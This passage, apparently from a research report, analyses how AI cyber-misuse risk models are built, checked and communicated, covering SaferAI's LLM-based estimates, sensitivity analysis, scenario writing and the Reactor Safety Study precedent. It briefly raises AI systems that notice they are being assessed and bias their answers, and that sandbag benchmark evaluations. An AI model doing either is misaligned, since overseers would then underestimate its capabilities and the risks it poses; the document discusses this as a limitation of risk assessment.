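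LLMs do estimate some things well. Given other AI systems' scores on a hacking benchmark, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted the score of an omitted system with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. On one of the benchmarks, their errors were about three to four times larger without the other scores, so they were not simply remembering the answers. These predictions work like the test questions in Cooke's method and have the same weakness, because placing one score among 20 similar ones is a different task from estimating how many people will become extortionists. Depending on the benchmark, only 39% to 80% of the LLMs' ranges of plausible scores contained the true score, so the LLMs were overconfident if those ranges are read as near-certain limits.

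Jackson and colleagues raise the further problem that the estimators are the same kind of system as the ones whose risk they assess. In the SaferAI study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and its score on Cybench also helped define the October 2025 level of AI capability. If its training data gives a false picture of what AI can do for criminals, the error enters the risk model, and another LLM trained on similar text may well repeat it. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable systems could recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers, though this is more a concern about the future than a finding about current systems.

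LLM estimators will also become less independent of the human experts as more studies come out. The SaferAI estimates have been public since December 2025. An LLM whose training data includes them might match the human experts from memory, so researchers need unpublished estimates for a fair comparison.

### SaferAI's scenarios and Berkeley's network

An independent second opinion would come from a team that chose its own structure and data. The main alternative to SaferAI's method comes from Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), they propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of each variable depends on others. SaferAI also represents its models as Bayesian networks, so the two groups differ mainly in what they put into them. SaferAI models one type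 of attacker carrying out one type of attack and calculates the expected damage per year. The Berkeley group wants to include wider conditions, such as the state of defences, and calculate the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

These outputs would be hard to compare. If a Berkeley network gave a 20% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion, the average yearly damage would have to be at least $200m. That would contradict a SaferAI estimate of $100m for the same harm, but would be consistent with an estimate of $250m or $25 billion.

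No two separate teams appear to have published risk models of the same AI-enabled harm yet. The Berkeley paper applies its method to phishing, but mainly to show which variables a network could contain and what evidence could inform them. Lorenz and Fritz estimated the same quantities as SaferAI, but they used its worksheets, and Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study. The closest thing to a repeated estimate of a catastrophe is the pair of surveys about an engineered epidemic in 2028, in which both panels gave a median of 0.3%. Those surveys collected opinions about the outcome and did not include a risk model.

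Even finished models from SaferAI and Berkeley would share some sources. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley warn that industry reports, which modellers rely on for baselines, may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. Averaging two models that both use such reports would not remove any exaggeration.

In a phishing experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The Berkeley paper cites this result, and Heiding co-wrote the SaferAI study. If both groups used his experiment, any error in it would affect both models. Their estimates of the uplift from AI could still differ greatly, depending on which baseline each group chose. The click rate for the AI's emails was 4.5 times the rate for ordinary phishing emails, but about the same as the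 rate for emails written by human experts.

### Asking for the total directly

Some critics of step-by-step models think it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts an AI system and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts can consider that criminals will flock to a profitable attack, that victims will then improve their defences, and that governments may step in if losses become severe, all of which a calculation that multiplies fixed factors leaves out. They can also use everything known about the system instead of only its scores on two benchmarks.

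These critics also distrust the agreement that comes from asking experts narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. A modeller who asks only about the steps and then multiplies the answers hides that disagreement, and may be using a structure that most of the experts would reject.

Defenders of the step-by-step method reply that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions at least make them consider the same one. The confusion over ransoms supports this, since a question about total damage leaves even more room for different readings. A total also does not show where the risk comes from, which anyone choosing a safeguard needs to know. Some older research by psychologists and statisticians found that people estimate better when someone breaks a question into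 parts, although it did not concern AI.

Whether multiplying estimates for each step is more accurate than estimating the total directly depends largely on whether the errors in the steps are independent. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, each typically off by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 2.3. If they all point in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. A direct estimate that is typically off by a factor of five would be less accurate than the model if the errors are independent, but more accurate if they all point in the same direction.

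AI misuse probably resembles the second case more than a reactor's pumps and valves do. As Jackson and colleagues point out, an AI system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. An expert who underestimates an AI system's ability at one step will therefore tend to underestimate it at the others.

Modellers could ask the same experts both kinds of question. If an expert's answers multiply to $500m a year but the expert expects only $100m, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the expert may be able to explain what the calculation leaves out. A match would be weaker evidence, because both figures would come from the same person.

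### Averages and rankings

When models disagree, Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging them and giving more weight to those that have predicted better. This works well for weather forecasts, but for catastrophes the weights would hardly change. If two equally weighted models give yearly probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, ten years without a catastrophe would lower their average only from 0.55% to 0.53%.

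Near-copies can change the average much more. If three other teams borrow the second model's assumptions and also arrive at 1 in 1,000, the average of all five is 0.28%, half the earlier estimate, although nobody has learned anything about the risk. Anyone who averages models therefore has to decide which ones count as separate, without any outcomes to base that decision on.

The workshop also suggested that agreement on the ranking of safeguards may matter more than agreement on totals. A ranking can be enough for setting priorities, but a match between rankings can be weak evidence when there are few safeguards. Three safeguards have only six possible orders, so two models that ranked them at random would agree one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five safeguards.

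The structure of two models can also guarantee that they agree. If both only multiply their factors and assume the same percentage effect for each safeguard, they will rank the safeguards in the same order, even if one puts the yearly damage at $1 million and the other at $1 billion. Their agreement shows only that both teams made similar assumptions about the safeguards.

When a model adds some of its factors together, an error in one of them can reverse the ranking. In the ransomware model, the damage from a successful attack is the ransom plus about $650,000 in recovery costs. Suppose better backups would cut recovery costs by 60%, and an email filter would prevent 40% of successful attacks. If the average ransom is $165,000, the backups reduce total damage by 48% and are better than the filter. If the average ransom is $550,000, the backups reduce total damage by only 33%, and the filter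 is better. Two LLM panels that both started from $165,000 would agree on the backups, and both would be wrong if the average was actually $550,000.

Agreement between models on how safeguards rank is more convincing when the models have different structures. For example, criminals who lose access to an AI system might give up in one model and switch to a competitor's system in another. If the same safeguard ranks first in both, a company can choose it without knowing how criminals would react.

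## Sensitivity analysis and what it leaves out

In a sensitivity analysis, modellers vary a risk model's inputs or structure to find out how much the output depends on each. They can do this without a second model to compare with. They also need no data on outcomes, so the method works as easily for an engineered epidemic as for invoice fraud.

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the main methods. It multiplies the number of attacks criminals attempt each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. At the central values, the total is 1,000 × 0.0024 × $10m, or $24m a year. The last two columns of the table show the total when one factor takes its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

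| Factor | Low | Central | High | Total at low | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $12m | $48m |
| Probability of success | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.72% | $8m | $72m |
| Damage per success | $2m | $10m | $50m | $5m | $120m |

### Varying one input, then all of them

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time. Here, changing damage per success moves the total more than changing either of the other factors. But this method holds the other factors at their central values, which may differ from their true values. Doubling the number of attempts adds $24m a year if each success costs $10m, and $120m if each costs $50m.

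A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the factors together. Let the low and high values be the 5th and 95th percentiles, and let the logarithm of each factor follow a bell curve, independently of the others. (The SaferAI models use a different family of curves, but the principle is the same.) The high values are 2, 3 and 5 times the central ones, so the 95th percentile of the total exceeds the central total by a factor of

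e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 7.9.

The total therefore has a 90% chance of lying between about $3m and $190m. Most of the spread comes from damage, which contributes 61% of the sum of the three squares. The probability of success contributes 28% and attempts 11%. If researchers knew the damage exactly, the factor of 7.9 would shrink to 3.7. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would only reduce it to 7.0.

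The average of the simulated totals is $53m, more than twice the central value, because a few very high results pull it up. The effect was stronger in the ransomware model that Murray and colleagues built from human experts' estimates, where the average total was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. An average like this depends heavily on the experts' high estimates, which are the ones they have the least experience to support.

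### Dividing up the effect of AI

A modeller may want to explain the increase in the total caused by AI, as well as the total's spread. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts, raises the probability of success by half and leaves the damage unchanged, so that the total goes from $24m to $72m. How much of the extra $48m is attributed to the attempts depends on the order in which the modeller changes the inputs. If the attempts change first, they add $24m and the higher success rate adds another $24m. If the success rate changes first, it adds $12m and the attempts add $36m.

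Shapley attribution, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint gain among players, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could change. It attributes $30m of the increase to attempts and $18m to the success rate. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the total, which makes the order irrelevant because doubling a factor always adds ln 2. Attempts then account for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the success rate accounts for 37%.

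Damage accounts for none of the effect of AI, although it was the largest source of uncertainty. Studying damage would help a researcher make the total more precise, but a company that wants to reduce the effect of AI should start with attempts.

No factor was the main driver in all nine SaferAI models. The number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per attack each mattered a lot in some scenarios and little in others, and some even fell. Attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The LLM estimators' stated reasons were that more attempts would attract the police and need more infrastructure than the attackers have. The individual attack steps also showed no consistent pattern. Getting into the network was one of the most important steps in many scenarios, but in others AI appeared to make it harder.

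Some of these falls may be artefacts. Murray and colleagues compare the average of each factor with and without AI, and the LLM estimators' narrow ranges alone can lower an average. They also rescale the contributions in each scenario so that their sizes add up to 100%, which hides the size of the overall effect. If AI doubled the attempts and halved the success rate, the chart would show +50% and −50%, even though the total had not changed.

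### Borgonovo's delta

To explain the uncertainty in the totals, Murray and colleagues used a measure that Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007. It asks how far the distribution of the total shifts when the modeller fixes one input. If f(y) is the distribution of the total and f(y | x) is the distribution once the input has the value x, then

δ = ½ × the average, over plausible values of x, of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy.

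The integral adds up the gaps between the two curves. δ is 0 if the input has no effect on the total, because the curves then coincide, and 1 if the input determines the total completely. In the small model, δ is about 0.36 for damage, 0.20 for the probability of success and 0.11 for attempts. The order is the same as before, but δ has an advantage over variance when a few simulated totals are enormous, because those few largely determine the variance, while δ compares the whole of both curves. δ is also the same whether the totals are expressed in dollars or in logarithms.

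Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four main factors in all nine scenarios, with no AI, with the AI of October 2025 and with AI that solves both benchmarks completely. No single factor explained the uncertainty in total risk by itself. They infer that all four contribute to a similar degree, but that doesn't follow from this finding alone. In the small model, no factor explains the uncertainty by itself either, yet damage has three times the delta of attempts.

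### Where to gather data

Murray and colleagues hope that such results will guide research towards the inputs where new evidence would help most. But if their four factors do contribute equally, and the total is uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction, learning one factor exactly would reduce that uncertainty only to a factor of 7.3. Learning two would reduce it to 5.1, and learning three to 3.2.

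A trial of a single attack step would narrow the range even less. If the uncertainty about success comes equally from five steps, each step accounts for a twentieth of the total uncertainty, and a perfect trial of one would narrow the range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 9.4. The better reason to run the trial is that it may show that an estimate is wrong, as the laboratory trial did with forecasts for novices.

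The largest source of uncertainty is not always the most useful thing to study. In the small model, a regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year would learn little from better data on damage, since the total is only $120m even at the high value. With a limit of $50m, the same data could show whether the total exceeds the limit.

Sensitivity analysis takes the experts' ranges as given. If an expert is overconfident about a factor, the analysis will rank it as unimportant, and researchers will have less reason to check it. In the small model, attempts contribute 11% of the spread because their high value is only twice the central one. If the range should have been a factor of ten in each direction, attempts would contribute 58% and damage 28%, and the advice on what to study would reverse. Murray and colleagues tested whether their ransomware experts gave wider ranges when their answers were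 further from the group average, as one might expect of people who know that others disagree. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

### Steps that share a cause

The analysis so far has changed only the model's numbers, but changing its structure can matter more. For example, each attack in the small model can be split into five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, all five succeed in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts, which is the central value in the table.

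Now let the attacker's skill affect every step. Half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 50% of the time, while the others manage 10%. The average for each step is still 30%, but the overall probability of success is

0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.6%,

more than six times higher. The expected damage rises from $24m to $156m a year. A modeller who varied the success probability between the table's low and high values would never have found this, because 1.6% is more than twice the high value.

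Experts can account for this without an explicit model of skill if they estimate the chance of completing each step for attackers who have completed every earlier one. Most attackers who complete the first step are skilled, so their chance of completing the second is 43%. The chances for the remaining steps are 48%, 50% and 50%, and multiplying all five gives 1.6% again. The SaferAI models use such conditional probabilities. However, an expert who considers only the step just before will give 43% for each of the last four steps and get 1.1%, and one who thinks of attackers in general will get 0.24%.

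The SaferAI models also estimate every factor at a stated benchmark score, which partly accounts for the AI's ability as a shared cause, but they leave out much of the remaining dependence. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say modellers can include it by adding a variable, such as skill, that influences several steps, or by using a copula, a function that links uncertain quantities without changing the distribution of each one. For simplicity, they used neither in the cybercrime models. Every step in those models also either succeeds or fails, whereas a real intruder may get in but leave traces that make later detection more likely.

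Ignoring a shared cause makes the estimate too low when an attacker must succeed at every step, but too high when any one of several techniques is enough. In some places the SaferAI models let an attacker try several such techniques and treat them as independent. With five techniques at 30% each, the chance that at least one works is 83%. If skill affects them all as above, the chance is only 69%, because unskilled attackers tend to fail at all five.

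The main factors may also rise together. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than experts think, attempts, success and damage could all be higher than expected. In the small model, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of factors raises the 95th percentile from $190m to about $400m, even though the central total and the range of every factor stay the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that all their models could be wrong for the same reason, because each assumes that benchmark scores reflect what the AI can do. The scores, and every estimate that depends on them, would be too low if testers failed to bring out the AI's full ability or if the AI deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other input if modellers included it.

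They also say that their method probably understates total risk where damage has a fat tail, for a reason unrelated to shared causes. A 95th percentile from their simulation is a pessimistic estimate of average damage, not of the damage in an exceptionally bad year.

### Paths that nobody listed

In a sensitivity analysis, modellers can vary only the factors they have included in the model. Engineers who assess reactors assume they can identify in advance most of the ways a plant can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits large language models poorly, because the models' reasoning is opaque and people use them in open-ended settings.

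Murray and colleagues at SaferAI started from lists of attackers, targets and methods that could be combined in 560 ways, and modelled nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and acknowledge that this introduced bias. Experts had suggested more novel threats, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), but the researchers thought that novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. They say modellers will need a different approach for threats that nobody has yet thought of.

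A scenario can also leave out some routes to the outcome. Modellers who use Bayesian networks normally add a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens in some way the network does not show. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak matters but set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

In the small model, if each attempt also has a 0.1% chance of succeeding by an unlisted route, the overall probability of success rises from 0.24% to 0.34%, and the expected damage from $24m to $34m. The error grows when someone uses the model to judge a safeguard. A measure that blocks 90% of attacks on the listed route seems to cut the expected damage to $2.4m. With the unlisted route included, about $12m remains, so the measure prevents only 64% of the expected damage. As safeguards on the listed routes improve, unlisted routes account for a larger share of the remaining damage.

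Nobody can directly measure a leak, the probability that a catastrophe happens through a cause the model omits. A modeller can try 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% and report how the total probability changes. This is more honest than assuming a leak of zero without saying so, but it does not show which value is right.

### Writing the missing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to leave out fewer scenarios. It divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who study only the first group are prone to what Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

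Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on a US programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One of its exercises describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, and even specifies the wind speed. For AI, a team of narrators would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, would estimate its yearly probability and the losses if it happened. The organisers would add these figures to their running estimate of total risk, publish the story and the figures, and then commission the next story.

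Carpenter and colleagues also try to show mathematically how much expected damage analysts miss by not doing this. If the underwriters give a scenario a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion, it adds $50 million a year to the expected damage. An analyst outside the process who has a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario anyway would underestimate the total by 80% of that, or $40 million a year, on average.

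The $40m measures the distance from the underwriters' estimate, but the underwriters could be wrong. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the scenario should add only $5m. The estimate of an analyst who never thought of it is then $5m too low, while the organisers' is $45m too high. Carpenter and colleagues first assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, so the errors make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. They separately consider what happens when frightening stories inflate the estimates. Their main protection is to keep the underwriters separate from the narrators, so that the underwriters can look at each story sceptically.

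Adding up the estimates can also give the wrong total. A bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour has a probability close to zero, but the relevant probability is that of any similar attack. If underwriters estimate only the exact scenario, the total will be far too low. If they instead estimate the whole class at, say, 1 in 1,000, and the narrators write ten variations on the same attack, the organisers may count it ten times and get 1 in 100. Someone therefore has to decide which stories describe the same event before adding the estimates.

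Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the estimated losses. They suggest running the process to see whether it helps managers and policymakers. This is close to Apostolakis's standard for reactors, and a story that leads a company to close a gap in its defences may well have been worth writing. But a vivid story can persuade managers even if it is improbable, so its influence on their decisions is poor evidence that the estimates are accurate.

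Some parts of the procedure could be tested more strictly. The organisers could archive their stories and check, a few years later, how many of the surprising incidents since then resembled one of the stories. If hardly any did, the narrators were not imagining the right things. Near-misses such as the AI agents' break-ins of 2026 would suit this check, because they happen often enough to be counted. Two teams of narrators could also work separately. If one wrote 40 scenarios and the other 25, with ten in common, the method used earlier for incident databases would give an estimate of about 100 scenarios in all. That would probably be too low, since both teams will think of the obvious scenarios and both may miss the strangest. The organisers could test underwriters on obscure past disasters whose losses are on record.

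None of these tests would check the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, or show when the narrators can stop. Carpenter and colleagues derive a rule that they should continue as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes. But that worth depends partly on how bad the next scenario is likely to be, which nobody can know before someone has imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that analysts who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not yet thought of.

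### Correcting for a flawed model

Instead of looking for each missing route, a modeller can assign a single probability to the possibility that the whole model is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the argument can fail through a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

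P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The earlier example, from the discussion of Narayanan and Kapoor, applies this formula. If the model's estimate is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and the risk is really one in a thousand, the combined estimate is about 11 in a million.

The correction matters most for very low probabilities. If a model estimates a 1% risk but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were flawed, the combined estimate is 1.09%, hardly different from the original. The correction also nearly always raises a low estimate, because the true risk can be a thousand times higher than an estimate of one in a million but can't be lower by more than one in a million.

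Both new inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the total in the main example is 2 in a million, and with a 10% chance it is about 101 in a million. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should use their average, 3.7%, which gives 38 in a million, most of it from the 10% guess. The record of earlier risk models might help narrow down the chance of a flaw, but the best-known cases are those in which a disaster followed, and it is unclear which of them resemble a model of AI misuse. The formula is still useful for deciding when to distrust a figure. If the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one is larger than the model's own estimate, refining that estimate further will achieve little.

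A result does not become more credible just because it stays the same when a modeller varies the inputs. Stability shows that the conclusion is coherent with the assumptions and does not depend on the exact value of one of them, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true. It is also easy to produce. If the experts in the small model replaced their factors of 2, 3 and 5 with the square roots of those numbers, without learning anything new about crime, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 2.8 instead of 7.9, and the model would look far more robust.

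## How unvalidated numbers gain authority

Most people who use a risk estimate have not read the report it comes from. They find it in a summary, a press release or another paper, and each writer who passes it on tends to leave out some caveats. If no other estimate exists, later authors will start from the published one. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, calls for risk estimates from developers without specifying how to make them, so companies have a reason to use the first published figure. By the time a figure appears in a rule, the people using it may not know that it began as a guess.

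### The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*

US nuclear regulators had to undo this process in 1979. Four years earlier, the NRC had published the *Reactor Safety Study* with an executive summary and a press release. Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, quoted the release in papers he sent to Congress. According to the release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), an article from that March, reports that people quoted the summary extensively to show that reactors were extremely safe, and gives Rasmussen himself as an example.

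In their 1978 review, Lewis and colleagues said the summary described the report poorly because it gave too little idea of how bad an accident could be and how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the Commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that nobody should have presented it as part of the study.

Lewis and colleagues found that the study greatly understated its error, but they could not say how large the error was. Nobody therefore knew whether the missing caveats would have changed the study's message. Even if the true risk were a hundred times the estimate, nuclear plants would still be a hundred times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other activities, but the error might have been larger than that.

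On 18 January 1979, the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It did not reject the whole study, and it supported wider use of such methods. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. If they compared nuclear power with other risks, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below anything experience had confirmed. They could send out the summary only with the review by Lewis and colleagues and the Commission's statement.

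By then, officials had been citing the study in environmental impact statements for several years. But an NRC document shows that regulators had already concluded in 1971 that the worst class of accident was too improbable to consider. They based that conclusion on general safety considerations, and the study later supplied numbers to support it.

The withdrawal left the Commission without a figure for the overall risk. Four days later, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that they should have published a brief statement of their grounds for licensing reactors long ago. He expected it to rely heavily on the safety record. Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, had cited that record in February, when it stood at about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation. Because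 no core had melted in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 147 per reactor-year, which is 136 times the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. The operating record was too short to replace that estimate, which helps to explain why people had relied on it. The accident at Three Mile Island happened about a month after Hendrie's testimony.

### From SaferAI's estimates to a proposed threshold

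A more recent case begins with SaferAI's cyber risk models. In the executive summary of their December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions "at this time". They left this advice out of the abstract, where the only caution is a mention of "significant uncertainty". The abstract also lists the uses they hope for, such as helping developers decide what to deploy and policymakers set risk thresholds. A reader who wanted to use the numbers could therefore find both encouragement and a warning in the report.

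Seven months later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used SaferAI's method to look for minimum thresholds that all AI companies could share. For cyberattacks, it proposes that a company add safeguards once its AI system can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No system had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since succeeded in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first, and in six of ten in a later evaluation.

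They also estimate the harm in dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide this among ten kinds of attack, and assume that AI adds between 2% and 20% more attempts of each kind. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and $4m of damage per success:

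50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4m = $12 billion.

Over all ten kinds of attack, public access to a system like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues do not repeat SaferAI's advice, but they give their own warnings. They call their inputs illustrative and tell readers not to base release decisions on them without independent validation. They also say that the harm model is "not a premise of the trigger", because the threshold is based on the observed change from no completed attacks to some.

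It is harder to find in their conclusions. They write that public access to the most advanced systems, even with ordinary safeguards, exceeds the range of acceptable harm, and that only internal use clearly falls below it. This judgment about release comes from the dollar model. They defend it by noting that the total stays above their $1 billion limit even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. That test varies only the cost of cybercrime and keeps the assumed number of extra attacks fixed.

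The limit is also so low that almost any assumption about extra attacks would exceed it. AI would only have to raise the $500 billion by 0.2%. The model gives about $49.9 billion even for a system that never completes the simulated attack. The dollar figures therefore count against public access on both sides of the proposed threshold, and give no reason to put the threshold where it is. (Anterola and colleagues also note that the $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, whereas their total consists mostly of many small crimes.)

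SaferAI's numbers changed meaning when Anterola and colleagues reused them. They copied the step probabilities from the ransomware baseline into a table and described them as taken "phase for phase", but left out two of the nine steps, which raised the product from 6.4% to 8.4%. They then compared the 8.4% with the 60% that Mythos Preview scored on the simulated network and called both figures estimates of the same quantity, but SaferAI's figures describe attackers without useful AI. They also cited the SaferAI report for "empirical probability estimates", although many of these were untested judgments.

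These slips have little effect on the result, because Anterola and colleagues left the 8.4% out of their total. Including it would have lowered the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. But the slips do show how a figure becomes an anchor. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's ransomware scenario involves a different attack from the one on the simulated network, and they use its probabilities as a placeholder until someone asks experts about the right attack. They also give single values where SaferAI gave ranges, and leave the simulation for later.

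Part of the threshold looks more rigorous than it is. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky success can't trigger the threshold. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a system succeeds at least once, so one lucky success still meets the requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A system that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

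They decline to set a threshold for biological weapons. They argue that in cybersecurity, researchers can correct a wrong estimate against breach reports and other records. For biological weapons, researchers have no usable record of attempts, successes or casualties, and no test that covers the whole path to an attack. They describe what a future threshold might look like, such as doubling an attacker's chance of success, but say nobody could apply it today.

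Not publishing a number was the right decision, and it shows that people who have a method for producing one can still choose not to publish it. The same reasoning called for more caution about cyberattacks. Breach reports can correct the baseline, but they don't show how many extra attacks AI causes, and the $67.9 billion estimate depends directly on that number.

No company has to follow the proposal, and Anterola and colleagues say that no existing body could enforce a shared threshold. But SaferAI's method is moving closer to regulation, because SaferAI leads the risk modelling in a consortium that studies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in connection with the EU's AI Act.

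### What numbers do to readers and estimators

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether a precise figure makes decision-makers bolder, as people who worry about false authority often assume. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and members of the public. They read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read the probabilities as words such as "likely", others as percentages. They then rated how strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

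Officials and members of the public tended to be more cautious when given numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read three cases, average support for acting was only 0.10 lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.

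These results count against the simplest version of the fear, but they may have another explanation. Friedman and colleagues translated "unlikely" as 35%, although earlier research they cite found that people typically take it to mean 16%. Officials who read that a raid had a 35% chance of harming civilians may have been more cautious than those who read that harm was "unlikely" because they understood the risk to be higher.

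In the hostage case, both versions also included the caveat that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a number presented with a caveat, whereas readers of the 1975 press release saw numbers without one.

Friedman and colleagues did find that people can judge less accurately when they express their judgments as numbers. In a second experiment, participants judged how likely statements about world affairs were to be true. The study scored each answer by the squared gap between the probability and the truth, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Someone who gives 90% to a false statement scores 0.81, and someone who gives 70% scores 0.49. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of converting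 the phrases to probabilities gave a gap of 6% to 11%, and the better half of the participants showed no significant gap.

Experts who supply probabilities for a risk model may be overconfident before anyone else reads their estimates. Training might help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

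Some communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will destroy trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text with one statistic, for example that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another saw a verbal caveat, which said that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with neither, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat, and only the verbal caveat lowered trust significantly.

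In a follow-up experiment, some people saw a range four times as wide as others did, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested a relatively wide range on 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number only slightly.

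Giving a range barely lowers readers' trust in a number, so official statisticians can be open about uncertainty without losing much trust. But readers ought to trust an unvalidated risk estimate less, and a range does little to warn them. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust more. Kerr and colleagues tested only uncertainty about a number, which they distinguish from doubts about the evidence behind it, and the evidence is the main problem with models of AI catastrophe.

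### Why words are no safer

Someone who calls the risk of an engineered epidemic "low" instead of giving a number is still guessing its probability, and readers cannot tell what the guess is. Friedman and colleagues used a seven-phrase scale from US intelligence guidelines on which "remote" covers 0% to 14%, so yearly probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in a million get the same label. The regulators who decided in 1971 that the worst reactor accidents were too improbable to consider had also made an estimate, but they gave critics no figure to dispute.

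In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how people interpret probability phrases, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. But a phrase still covers a range of probabilities, and its author can reinterpret it after the event, for example by saying that a "low" risk never meant an impossible one.

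Forecasters who give numbers leave a record that others can score. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study whether precision improves accuracy. Nobody will have such a record for catastrophes, but published numbers still let readers check a calculation. Readers can tell that two steps are missing from Anterola and colleagues' table only because SaferAI had published a percentage for each.

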